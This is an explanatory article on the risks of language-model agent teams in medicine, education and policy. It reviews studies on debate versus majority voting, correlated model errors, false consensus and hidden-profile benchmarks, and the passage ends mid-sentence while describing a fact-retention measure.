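# Risks of language-model agent teams in healthcare, education and public policy

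## What is an agent team, and where is it used for serious decisions?

A language-model agent team is a group of running copies of a language model that exchange messages about a case and return one joint answer. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives in a plausible way. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers have built teams to discuss medical cases, mark student work and act out public consultations, usually by imitating the committees in which people do these jobs. Researchers repeatedly raise the concerns that a team may treat people differently according to their sex, race or income, and that its members may all agree although none of them has checked the evidence.

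### The parts of a team

An agent is one running instance of a model with its own instructions and often its own information or tools, such as access to a patient's record. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* distinguishes models that answer in a single pass from agents, which can work through several steps, draw on what happened earlier and use outside software.

A persona is the part of an agent's instructions that describes the role it should play or how it should behave, for instance as a cautious thoracic surgeon. In many teams, the "surgeon" and the "radiologist" are the same model with the same training, and the persona only affects which parts of that training show up in the answer, so a panel of five can share the same blind spots. Some teams mix models from different developers for this reason.

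A round is one pass in which the agents write their messages. In a debate, they answer, read each other's answers and revise over several rounds. The topology is the pattern of who reads whose messages. All the agents may read each other's messages, or each specialist may report only to a chair, which runs the discussion or makes the final decision. Agents can also work in a line, each starting from what the previous one wrote. A mistake by the first agent in a line reaches all the others, which may not have the original record to check it against.

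Finally, an aggregation rule turns several answers into one. A majority vote takes the most common of several independent answers, with no discussion. In a Borda count, each agent ranks all the options, and the option with the most points from those rankings wins. Another option is for the chair to read everything and decide. The choice of rule can matter a good deal. *MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) compared rules for GPT-4 agents on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing examination. Majority voting scored 80.6% and the Borda count 70.3%, though the Borda score had a margin of 8.5 points either way.

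### One case from first opinions to ruling

In an invented case, a 71-year-old woman has a small lung tumour. The options are surgery, focused radiotherapy, or waiting and scanning again. Three specialist agents have the scan report. Only the chest physician agent also has her breathing tests, which show that her lungs are too weak for an operation.

In the first round, the surgeon and the oncologist rank surgery first, radiotherapy second and waiting last. The chest physician ranks radiotherapy first, waiting second and surgery last. A majority vote at this point would select surgery, which is the wrong answer.

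If there is a second round, the surgeon and the oncologist may read the breathing tests, see that these rule out an operation, and switch to radiotherapy. Or the chest physician may drop the objection because two colleagues disagree, though neither has offered a new fact. Changing an answer because others hold a different one, whatever their reasons, is called conformity. In both cases, the chair receives three matching opinions and writes up a unanimous recommendation.

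Measuring the agreement does not help to tell the endings apart. *Multi-Agent Medical Decision Consensus Matrix System* (2025), a research design with seven virtual cancer specialists, uses a coefficient named after the statistician Maurice Kendall. In its standard form, for *m* agents ranking *n* options, it is

W = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)),

where *S* measures how far apart the options' rank totals lie: take each total's distance from the average total, square it and add up the results. W runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). In the first round above, the totals are 5 for surgery, 5 for radiotherapy and 8 for waiting, so *S* is 6 and W is 0.33. Once all three agents share a ranking, *S* is 18 and W is 1, whether they settled on radiotherapy because of the breathing tests or on surgery because the chest physician gave way.

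The invented team is a simplified version of a design from late 2023. In *MedAgents* (Tang, Zou and colleagues, 2023), a model chose relevant specialties for an exam question, wrote an analysis in the persona of each specialist and condensed the analyses into a report. The specialists then voted on the report. Any that voted no proposed a change, the model rewrote the report, and they voted again until everyone approved or the team had used five attempts. A last step chose the answer from the report even if the fifth attempt had failed, so the procedure could end with an objection unresolved.

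With GPT-4, the method averaged 86.7% across nine sets of questions, against 83.0% for a single model that reasoned through each question five times and gave its most common answer. Tang and colleagues also added the steps one at a time on MedQA. A single step-by-step prompt scored 55%. The separate specialist analyses raised this to 62% and the joint report to 65%, while the discussion added only two more points, for 67%. In another test, removing the least relevant specialist raised accuracy from 63.8% to 66.2%, which suggests that an extra perspective does not always help.

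Kim and colleagues' MDAgents adjusts the size of the team to the case. A chair first sorts each question by complexity. One agent answers the simple questions. A team discusses the intermediate ones in rounds, with feedback from the chair when its members disagree. The hardest go through a series of teams that pass reports along to a final review group. The system scored highest on seven of ten benchmarks, beating the best earlier method by up to 4.2%. Both designs are now dated. They ran on models that newer ones have long since surpassed, and they answered test questions rather than treating patients. Their template of specialist personas, discussion and a final decision-maker is still in use.

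### Three uses with different risks

A decision is high-stakes when a mistake can seriously damage someone's health, education, income or rights, and that person cannot easily get the decision reversed. Agent teams can be involved in such decisions in three ways.

Some teams recommend a decision about a person, such as which treatment to give or whether to renew a prescription. A wrong recommendation harms that person, and how badly depends largely on whether a human checks it before anyone acts on it.

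Other teams grade or judge. In a simple essay-scoring design, one agent assesses the argument, another the use of evidence and a third the language. They compare marks, and a chair decides the final score. The danger is that people will be compared unfairly. If the team marks pupils who write in a particular dialect half a mark too low, each mark may look defensible, but those pupils as a group will rank lower than they should.

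Developers also use models to grade other models, and an inaccurate grader can lead them to approve a bad system. In *Healthcare Agent Orchestrator (HAO) for Patient Summarization in Molecular Tumor Boards*, Blondeel, Preston and colleagues (2025) used a language model to break machine-written patient summaries into separate factual claims and compare those claims with reference summaries. The model's judgments of whether the reference supported a claim matched those of medically trained reviewers in 88% of cases. Blondeel and colleagues advise treating such scores as a rough guide and pairing them with human checks.

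Third, agents stand in for people. In *AgentClinic*, a test environment for models of the Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 generation, the model has to gather information from a simulated patient instead of reading a finished case description. Diagnostic accuracy could fall below a tenth of its level on the same problems in written form. *Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education* (Li and Lutfi, 2026) reviews simulated patients that medical students use to practise interviewing.

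In public policy, the simulated people would be citizens, officials or interest groups. The University of Birmingham's *Agents Who Argue* reports on a July 2025 workshop where researchers and public servants sketched tools for anticipating social scenarios and mapping the stakeholders in a political system. These tools were proposals, still some way from being working services. Such a simulation doesn't directly make decisions about anyone, but it does harm when a teacher or a minister treats the simulated views as evidence of what real patients or citizens think.

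### What hospitals run, and what is still research

Most of this work is still research. Ardic's November 2026 review, *Clinical AI agents*, found that the evidence still consists largely of technical validation, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with few prospective trials in routine care. *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research*, a wider survey of published studies, reached a similar conclusion and also found that researchers rarely measured clinical outcomes or safety.

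Microsoft's Healthcare Agent Orchestrator, launched in May 2025, has attracted the most prominent hospitals of any agent team. Its first purpose is to help tumour boards, the meetings at which radiologists, pathologists, surgeons and oncologists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. Microsoft's *Developing next-generation cancer care management with multi-agent orchestration* describes separate agents that put the patient's history in date order, read radiology images, determine the cancer's stage, consult treatment guidelines, look for clinical trials and write the report. An orchestrator selects the agents each case needs, manages their turns and records intermediate results. Clinicians put questions to it in Microsoft Teams, a messaging program.

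The agents in this system each do one part of the work, and the staging agent does not argue with the radiology agent about what to do. They mostly prepare material for a human meeting, which decides on the treatment. Blondeel and colleagues tested only the patient-history agent, on the records of 71 patients, and left testing the full team for later work. Microsoft offers the software for research and development and warns against using it in clinical settings as it stands.

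Stanford has gone furthest towards routine use, with AI summaries displayed at its hospital's thoracic tumour board. In *Development, Evaluation, and Deployment of a Multi-Agent System for Thoracic Tumor Board*, Ellis-Caleo, Keyes and colleagues began with a manual workflow for producing the summaries. They then compared several automated methods with summaries by physicians, put one of those methods into service and monitored it. *VISTA Architect* (Kiiskinen, Fries and colleagues, 2026), which describes a newer Stanford research system, confirms that AI summarisation has become part of the board's routine practice. Stanford was also exploring Microsoft's Orchestrator, but the board's use of summaries is not evidence that the Orchestrator has entered routine care.

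The Mayo Clinic tested the system on past records. In *A Retrospective Evaluation of the Microsoft Healthcare Agent Orchestrator*, five physicians completed 57 surveys on summaries of breast, liver and bile-duct, and brain cancer cases. Oncology trainees took about 14 minutes less per patient to review a summary than to write one, although some of that difference may be because they had already seen the same cases. The evaluation did not show that the system was safe or ready for routine use.

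Oxford's project comes closer to the treatment decision. The University of Oxford's *Oxford-built multi-agent assistant for cancer care to be piloted* (2025) describes TrustedMDT, which runs through the Orchestrator and has three main agents: one summarises the record, one determines the stage of the cancer and one drafts a treatment plan. The approved study uses anonymous past cases first and then simulated meetings with the hospital's clinicians, who make the final decision. Oxford University Hospitals' study register lists the project as *Evaluation and simulated pilot deployment of "TrustedMDT-Copilot"*, which is more exact than the reference in Microsoft's *Agentic AI in action* to agents that Oxford has "built and deployed".

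A summary can still do harm. The University of Oxford cites a Cancer Research UK review which found that tumour boards often have less than two minutes to discuss a patient, so few doctors will reopen the full record to check for what a summary left out. Li, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Future of AI in Clinical Collaboration*, watched 16 oncologists prepare cases with the Orchestrator and with Microsoft's general assistant, Copilot. The oncologists were sceptical of the treatments that the AI recommended but often trusted its summaries too much, and links to the sources did not correct this.

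One American programme lets an AI system take part in the decision itself. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced a pilot in which Doctronic's software renews routine prescriptions. The announcement describes the platform as "multi-agent" but doesn't explain how the agents divide the work or whether they discuss anything, so the pilot is weak evidence about agent teams. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, and physicians check the output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

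Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, when doctors still reviewed the cases. The system recommended renewal in 72% of them, and the reviewing physicians agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review. Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that by July 2026 the state's medical board wanted the pilot halted.

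### Why builders expect teams to help, and what can go wrong

The arguments for agent teams are similar to those for human committees. Dividing the work lets each agent handle a narrower task with the right documents and tools, which is the main reason for Microsoft's design. A second agent may catch the first one's mistake. Agents with different personas may raise considerations that a single answer would miss, which is much of the appeal for policy work.

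These expectations are reasonable but hard to test fairly, because a team uses far more computing than a single answer does. *TumorBoard* (2026), a research system for brain-cancer cases, therefore gives every version the same model, documents and total amount of computing. It attributes a gain to the team only if the gain remains under these equal conditions.

The hoped-for benefit of a team also depends on the agents actually checking each other. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* that most evaluations of medical teams score the final answer and don't examine the discussion. False consensus is agreement that the agents did not reach by checking the evidence or resolving their disagreement. This happened in the invented team when the chest physician gave way. Accuracy scores miss false consensus because it can occur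 even when the final answer is correct.

Social bias is a systematic difference in treatment or accuracy between groups such as sexes, races or income classes. A tester could look for it by running the lung-cancer case many times, changing only the patient's income. One changed recommendation may be chance, since the same model can answer differently between runs. If the poorer patient gets the less effective treatment more often over hundreds of runs, the team is biased. Discussion can also hide the source of such a difference. Suppose the first agent assumes that a poor patient will miss radiotherapy appointments, and two others repeat the assumption in their own words. The chair then receives three specialist opinions based on an assumption that appears nowhere in the patient's record.

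## Does discussion improve the answer, or does the vote do the work?

Taking a majority vote among several agents can improve the answer even if the agents never communicate, because the vote cancels out some of their individual mistakes. So when a debating team beats a single agent, the discussion may have contributed nothing. To find out, researchers need to compare the team with a vote among agents that didn't communicate.

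### Debate against a plain vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debate with voting alone, using teams of five agents on seven benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The benchmarks cover arithmetic, school mathematics, professional medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and judging which of two chatbot replies is better. All five agents in a team were copies of one small model from 2024, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B. They debated for two, three or five rounds and then voted. Choi and colleagues also varied the topology, so that every agent read all the others' answers, each read only some of them, or a central agent combined the answers after each round. They compared the nine resulting versions of debate with a majority vote on five first answers.

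| | Qwen, all seven | Qwen, medicine | Llama, all seven | Llama, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 78.7% | 62.0% | 74.4% |
| Best debate | 73.8% | 81.6% | 69.9% | 80.2% |
| Worst debate | 65.5% | 80.5% | 56.7% | 58.5% |
| Majority vote | 76.9% | 79.4% | 72.4% | 82.0% |

The plain vote had the highest average with both models. In medicine, all nine versions of debate beat the vote with Qwen, but the vote beat all nine with Llama. The Llama team also scored far below a single agent after five rounds under a central agent. Most of these medical differences are small. Out of 272 questions, the best version of debate got six more right than the vote with Qwen and five fewer with Llama. This comparison also favors debate, because it uses the best of nine versions, picked after seeing the scores.

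The Qwen average depends heavily on the arithmetic questions, where the vote scored 99% and the debate method with the best overall score got 76%. Without arithmetic, that method averages 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. With Llama, the vote still leads by about two points when arithmetic is excluded. Voting was therefore clearly better at arithmetic and about as good as debate or somewhat better on the other questions, and it used less computation.

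Choi and colleagues also tested three GPT-4 agents on four of the benchmarks, and debate and voting scored within about a point and a half of each other. When they gave the Qwen agents personas such as doctor, psychologist and programmer, debate scored 84.2% in medicine and voting scored 82.4%, again a difference of five questions.

Earlier researchers often found that debate beat voting, perhaps partly because of the software that extracted the final answer from each agent's text. With an older extraction method, Choi and colleagues found that debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% on school mathematics. When they told the agents to write the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%.

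### Why debate leaves the average belief where it was

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent's opinion consists of a positive weight for each option. Let α be the weight on the correct option and *A* the sum of all the weights. The agent's belief in the correct answer is then

*p* = α / *A*,

which is also the probability that it gives that answer. In each round the agent reads *n* answers, including its own previous one, and adds 1 to an option's weight for every answer that chose it. If *c* of the *n* answers are correct, its new belief is

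*p*′ = (α + *c*) / (*A* + *n*).

Suppose that the agents it reads are, on average, exactly as likely to be right as it is. The expected number of correct answers is then *np*. Since α equals *pA*, the expected new belief is

E[*p*′] = (*pA* + *np*) / (*A* + *n*) = *p*.

Here E is the average over all possible outcomes of the round. A quantity is called a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game. It goes up and down, but on average another round leaves it unchanged.

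An agent with a weight of 3 on the correct option and 2 on a wrong one has a belief of 0.6 in the correct option. Suppose it reads five answers, each with a 0.6 chance of being right. On average three of them are right, so its expected new belief is (3 + 3) / (5 + 5), which is still 0.6. In a single round, the belief can rise to 0.8 if all five answers are right or fall to 0.3 if none are.

The vote improves accuracy in this model. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68.3% of the time. One round of debate before the vote lowers this slightly, to 66.7%, because all five agents have read the same answers and their votes are less independent. If most of the first answers happen to be wrong, they pull the whole team in the wrong direction.

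The experiments only roughly fit the theory. In medicine, the average Qwen agent's accuracy stayed at about 80% through five rounds of debate, as the theory predicts. In formal logic, debate lowered it from 49% to 40%, which a martingale doesn't explain.

### What the proof leaves out

The agents in the proof count answers and ignore the reasons for them. If one agent writes "radiotherapy, because her lungs are too weak for surgery", the others add 1 to the weight on radiotherapy, just as they would if it had written only "radiotherapy". A real agent can change its answer because of one good argument or keep it despite four bad ones.

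The proof depends on this assumption. If correct answers tend to come with better arguments, so that each one adds 2 to the weight while a wrong answer still adds 1, the expected belief in the example above rises from 0.6 to about 0.68 in a single round. If the wrong answers are more persuasive and count double, it falls to about 0.51. The proof therefore shows that debate has no benefit on average unless something, such as better arguments, makes the correct answers more influential than the wrong ones.

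Correct answers do not seem to have had much of an advantage in debate among the small models in the experiment. Choi and colleagues tested this by using the answer key to freeze any agent that gave a correct answer, so that debate could no longer change that answer. The Qwen average rose above 82%, well ahead of the plain vote, so ordinary debate was evidently losing many correct answers that some agent had already found. Because no answer key is available in practice, they also tried two rules that steer agents towards the previous round's majority. These raised the best debate average to 76.3%, just short of the 76.9% from voting without debate.

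The proof also requires that each agent read answers from agents that are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. That holds for identical agents that all read each other, but it can fail when one agent has information the others lack. The chest physician was that agent in the invented lung-cancer case, and the team could reach the right answer only if the others learned of the breathing tests. Real teams often lose such facts in discussion. Every agent in Choi and colleagues' benchmarks saw the same question, so none had private facts to contribute.

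These experiments are good evidence against having copies of a small model debate a self-contained exam question. They provide much less evidence about teams whose members hold different records, or about stronger models, which may be better at recognising a sound argument.

### When agents make the same mistakes

One weakness of voting is that it relies on the agents making different mistakes. If five independent agents choose between two treatments and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. That figure is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three, four and five agents are right, which are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168.

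Now suppose that in 60% of cases all five agents simply give the same answer, as if they had copied it from one of them. In those cases the team is right only 70% of the time, like a single agent. Its overall accuracy is

0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.837 = 0.755.

The benefit of voting has shrunk from 14 points to between 5 and 6. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If five independent agents are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time, because voting amplifies whichever answer the agents tend to prefer.

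Using models from several developers should make the mistakes more varied, but recent measurements suggest that it helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models in sets of 349, 71 and 20. When both models in a pair were wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. One Google model and one from the company Writer did so on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two have no publicly known connection. The more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so choosing the best available models for a medical panel also tends to mean choosing models that make many of the same mistakes.

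In a test on Colombian law, a majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5% (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 2026). Models that answered a question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting doesn't reveal which one. Developers need a test with known answers to find the best model, but once they have one, relying on that model can be better than letting weaker models outvote it.

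*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models were wrong on six of the questions, and both families were highly confident in some of the errors they shared. The sample is too small to establish how common this is, but the result illustrates why agreement between models from rival companies falls short of independent confirmation. Debate can do little to correct such errors, because the agents agree from the start.

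### Splitting up the work

Many agent teams divide the work instead of debating or voting, so the case against debate doesn't apply to them. According to the review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, 45% of clinical multi-agent studies pass work from one agent to the next, and 36% use a supervisor that assigns tasks and combines the results. Only 9% have several agents answer the same question and then vote.

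The most dramatic results come from *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on batches of 5 to 80 unrelated tasks: finding medical abstracts, extracting details from hospital discharge notes and calculating drug doses. Either a single agent received the whole batch, or an orchestrator passed each task to a separate worker agent with one suitable tool. The workers did not discuss the tasks with each other.

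Across four models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B), the team's accuracy fell from 90.6% with 5 tasks to 65.3% with 80, while the single agent's fell from 73.1% to 16.6%. GPT-4.1-mini did best. On the largest batches, its team was still 91.4% accurate and its single agent 33.9%.

Extra computing cannot explain this gain. With 80 tasks, the GPT-4.1-mini team used about 60,000 tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. The single agent used 3.9 million because it kept working through a growing record of the whole batch. Some of the large single-agent runs with Llama and Qwen failed to return a valid answer, which makes the pooled comparison harder to interpret.

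Klang and colleagues left out an obvious comparison with a single agent that takes the tasks one at a time and starts afresh after each. Such an agent would probably avoid most of the overload too. Their study provides good evidence that developers should keep unrelated tasks apart, but it doesn't show that several agents make better clinical decisions than one. They also chose tasks with fixed correct answers rather than clinical judgments.

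*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a real decision. Its system chooses among four options for a suspected stroke: clot-dissolving drugs, mechanical removal of the clot, standard medical care, or a conclusion that the patient has not had the kind of stroke in question. One agent summarises the case, another works through four guideline-based diagnostic steps, and a third restricts the answer to the four options, with no debate between them.

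On 1,920 past cases from two hospitals and published reports, the framework raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 68.5% to 83.0% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 72.4% to 82.5%. Across the models tested, the average rate of invented information fell from 33.6% to 20.6%, and the rate of omissions from 38.5% to 24.5%. The improvements are substantial, but the single models had a harder task. They wrote free-text answers that an automated grader had to interpret, while the framework chose from four fixed options. They also answered in one turn, without the separate summary that the framework supplied.

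In Yan and colleagues' analysis of the components, the short sequence of diagnostic steps added 6.3 percentage points over a direct prompt, the four fixed options added 3.8, and the summary, the part most like a colleague's contribution, added only 0.6. A developer could put the diagnostic steps and the options into a single agent's instructions. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* reports a similar result. Dividing the work among agents reliably improved the detection of warning signs only when the prompts also contained clinical guidelines.

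In a separate experiment by Yan and colleagues, 12 physicians saw DeepSeek-R1's recommendations for some cases but not others. They chose the right treatment 88.6% of the time with the recommendations and 73.1% without them. This is encouraging evidence for AI support in stroke care, particularly for junior doctors and non-specialists, who gained the most. But the experiment compared AI support only with no AI support, so we can't tell from it whether a team helps physicians more than a single agent with the same guidelines.

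### Comparisons at equal computing cost

A team that uses five times as many tokens as a single agent should at least beat a vote among five independent answers, which would cost the same. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, point out that a typical team differs from the single agent it is compared with in several ways at once. It generates more answers, reads more text, has a chair, uses different prompts and sometimes consults extra documents. If the team does better, any of these differences could be the reason.

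Their own benchmark illustrates the difficulty. Eight models each acted as a panel of up to five specialists on 190 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The specialists first wrote separate opinions, then spent up to five rounds reviewing a joint report, voting on whether to accept it and letting a moderator revise it. An automated judge, calibrated against physicians' ratings, scored the final reports above the main specialist's original opinion on all five criteria it applied to both.

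The final report, however, drew on every specialist's opinion and on all the reviews. The procedure used an average of 107,000 tokens per case for free-form reports and 133,000 for structured ones. Bokov and colleagues did not give one agent working alone the same token budget to check and rewrite its own opinion, so the improvement may come from the extra work rather than the exchange between specialists.

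Using more tokens did not guarantee better reports. GPT-5.6-Sol's free-form reports averaged 2.71 out of 3 with 65,000 tokens per case, while GPT-OSS-120B's averaged 2.54 with 207,000. Consensus was also a weak indicator of quality, because the panels reached it in 97.8% of all runs, and the model with the lowest-scoring reports reached it in about 98% of its own.

*Clinical Agents* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence here that a well-designed team can beat repeated sampling. The system takes a case through five stages, from referral to treatment. An orchestrator decides which specialist agent to use next, checks whether the evidence supports the current diagnosis, and goes back to the record if something important is missing. The system can also consult guidelines and past cases. Ge and colleagues compared it with a majority vote over several independent runs of a simpler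 procedure. They used GPT-5.2 throughout and scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Method | Average score | Tokens per case | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three runs and a vote | 0.457 | 45,265 | $0.12 |
| Seven runs and a vote | 0.458 | 104,733 | $0.30 |
| MedAgents | 0.455 | 44,599 | $0.13 |
| ClinicalAgents | 0.511 | 23,438 | $0.07 |

More than doubling the number of runs barely changed the score for repeated sampling, while ClinicalAgents scored higher with less than a quarter of the tokens that seven runs used. Extra computing therefore can't explain its advantage. Access to guidelines and past cases explains some of it, since the system's score fell to 0.496 without them, but that is still well above the score for repeated sampling. Majority voting also works less well for combining lists of tests and treatments than for choosing among multiple-choice answers, which may have lowered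 the repeated-sampling score.

The table also shows that MedAgents, the 2023 design in which specialists discuss and revise a report until they all approve it, used about as many tokens as three independent runs and scored marginally lower. A procedure for finding missing evidence seems to have helped ClinicalAgents. When its first diagnosis was wrong, it went back for more evidence in 83% of cases and eventually reached the right diagnosis in 64%. On ordinary medical exam questions, which leave little to look up, its advantage over other methods was not statistically significant.

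*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six team designs with a single agent in a shared test environment called BenchAgent. All of them used GPT-4.1 on 3,302 problems in mathematics, reasoning, reading, coding and following instructions. The researchers repeated the whole test three times.

| Design | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 30,037 |
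| Single agent | 76.7% | 23,713 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,023 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 32,987 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 8,654 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 7,725 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 11,635 |

Fu and colleagues gave each agent run the same step limit but did not equalise total tokens. The debate team used 39% more tokens than the single agent and still scored lower, so an equal token budget would be unlikely to put it ahead. Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen used far fewer tokens and might improve with more. EvoAgent, which repeatedly rewrites its agents' instructions, beat the single agent in all three runs but used 27% more tokens, and a vote among several single agents might have scored as well.

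The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Debate raised scores by almost 10 points on one coding benchmark and lowered them by 21 on competition mathematics. Fu and colleagues compared the first agent's answer with the team's final one to trace some of ChatEval's losses on school mathematics. Across 371 problems, the team changed 36 correct answers to wrong ones and corrected only 6 wrong ones. Choi and colleagues found the same loss of correct answers with a weaker model.

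Medical results are similarly mixed. The audit by Zhu, Gu and colleagues found uneven gains in accuracy across clinical teams. The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites a benchmark in which clinical agents used 10 to 100 times as many tokens for accuracy gains of 0.5% to 8.9%, none statistically significant.

With GPT-4.1, splitting up the work did better than a single agent or a debate team on a separate set of 165 problems that required searching the web, reading files and using tools. Jarvis, in which a planner divides the problem into subtasks for other agents, solved 46.7% of them. The single agent solved 37.6% and used more tokens than Jarvis, while the debate team solved 37.0%. With Qwen3-32B, however, the single agent solved 30.9%, Jarvis solved 26.1%, and the other five teams solved even fewer. A developer who changes the underlying model would therefore have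 to repeat the comparison. Fu and colleagues ran this test only once per model.

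## How can agents agree without reasoning well?

Agents may agree because they have pooled their information and found the best-supported answer. They may also agree because a decisive fact never came up, because it was mentioned but left out of later messages, or because some of them gave in without hearing a good reason. To tell these cases apart, researchers have built experiments where they know which agent holds each fact and can track what happens to it.

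### Facts that nobody mentions

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden profile in 1985 to study how groups of people pool information. In a hidden profile, the facts that all members share favour a wrong option, and members can identify the right one only by combining facts that each holds privately. The invented lung-cancer case came close to this, except that the chest physician had enough information to find the right answer alone.

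A private fact, known to only one member of a group, is less likely to come up than a fact everyone knows, because fewer people can mention it. Suppose each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A private fact then comes up 30% of the time, while a fact that all four know comes up 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of the time. *Consilience* (2026), a paper on managing communication between agents, cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod that found this pattern in human groups. The groups discussed shared facts much more than private ones, and were less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members had all the facts.

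Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a benchmark of 65 hidden profiles for agents, called HiddenBench. In one task, four agents must decide where to evacuate a village. All of them have these facts:

- West City lies across a bridge, and its hotels are ready with supplies.
- East Town lies beyond a tunnel and offers shelter and volunteers.
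- North Hill has a driveway and walking trails, but a mudslide has blocked the trails. Its school can take people in but lacks privacy.

North Hill looks like the worst choice. Each agent also has one private fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading to the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

None of these facts means much alone. The river level and the dam release together imply that the bridge is about to flood, which rules out West City. The truck's route and the fire together imply that the way to East Town is blocked too. That leaves North Hill, whose driveway is still open. If the team discusses only the river and the dam, it will probably reject West City and choose East Town, so sharing half of the private facts can replace one wrong answer with another.

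Nobody told the agents that their information differed. Each kept its own facts in its instructions throughout the discussion, wrote messages of one or two sentences, and voted before and after. Across 15 models, agents chose the right option 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly 67.1% of the time in teams and about 98% of the time alone with all the facts. GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion. Models that reasoned well alone did not reliably do well in teams. These models date from about 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

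Part of the gap comes from how Li and colleagues chose the tasks. GPT-4.1 generated 57 of the 65 tasks, and the researchers kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents scored at least 80% with all the facts and at most 20% without them. The low starting score and high ceiling are therefore by design, and the useful result is how far discussion moves a team from one towards the other.

People also fell short, though by less. The researchers recruited 96 people in groups of four for three of the tasks. They gave them 15 minutes to chat and paid them for correct answers.

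| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed 54% of the gap for people and 31% for GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1 was better at solving the tasks when given full information. The comparison is rough because it covers only three tasks and 24 human groups.

The agents' main difficulty was getting the facts into the discussion. When Li and colleagues made each agent share all its information in its first message, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The size of the gain is uncertain because both starting scores are far below the same models' scores on larger sets of HiddenBench tasks, but the scores after disclosure are close to 100%.

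Milder measures were less effective. On the three tasks in the table, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Longer discussion did not solve the problem, since accuracy was 23.3% after 15 rounds and 13.3% after 20. A short procedure for exchanging facts before deciding worked much better.

Li and colleagues also conclude that larger teams do worse. Discussion improved GPT-4.1's accuracy by 34.8 points with three agents, 25.0 with four, 6.4 with five, 19.7 with six and 0.6 with seven. The decline isn't steady, and the last three figures are based on only five tasks each. Tasks for larger teams are also harder, because every agent holds a fact that the team needs. If each private fact had an 80% chance of being mentioned, a team of three would mention all of them 51% of the time, and a team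 of seven only 21%.

More recent experiments suggest that stronger reasoning alone doesn't solve the problem. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, tested nine models in August and September 2026. Discussion brought large gains on HiddenBench, so the failure is far from universal. But on their own hidden profile task, models that reason before answering tended to share facts that supported their current answer and withhold those that pointed to the right one. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, more often shared enough evidence to settle the question. It used that evidence less well but still gained more from discussion. Each message could carry only one private fact, so the agents had to choose what to share, and a team that could share everything might do better.

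### Facts that drop out of the discussion

A fact that is mentioned once may not reach the final decision. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed DelibTrace, a method for following individual facts from round to round. They applied it to 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories. In one dilemma, someone has reminded their boyfriend several times to renew his passport and now plans to say nothing more and go on holiday alone if he misses the deadline.

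GPT-5 first breaks the background into atomic facts, which are short, checkable statements that make sense on their own, such as "his passport expired in May 2018". It marks a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone judges the case. Each agent receives some of the facts and an assigned yes-or-no answer to a question such as "Is the author wrong?" The agent writes a first post and then revises its view over three rounds.

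Wan and colleagues measure retention by comparing two sets of facts, *X* at the start and *Y* in the later messages:

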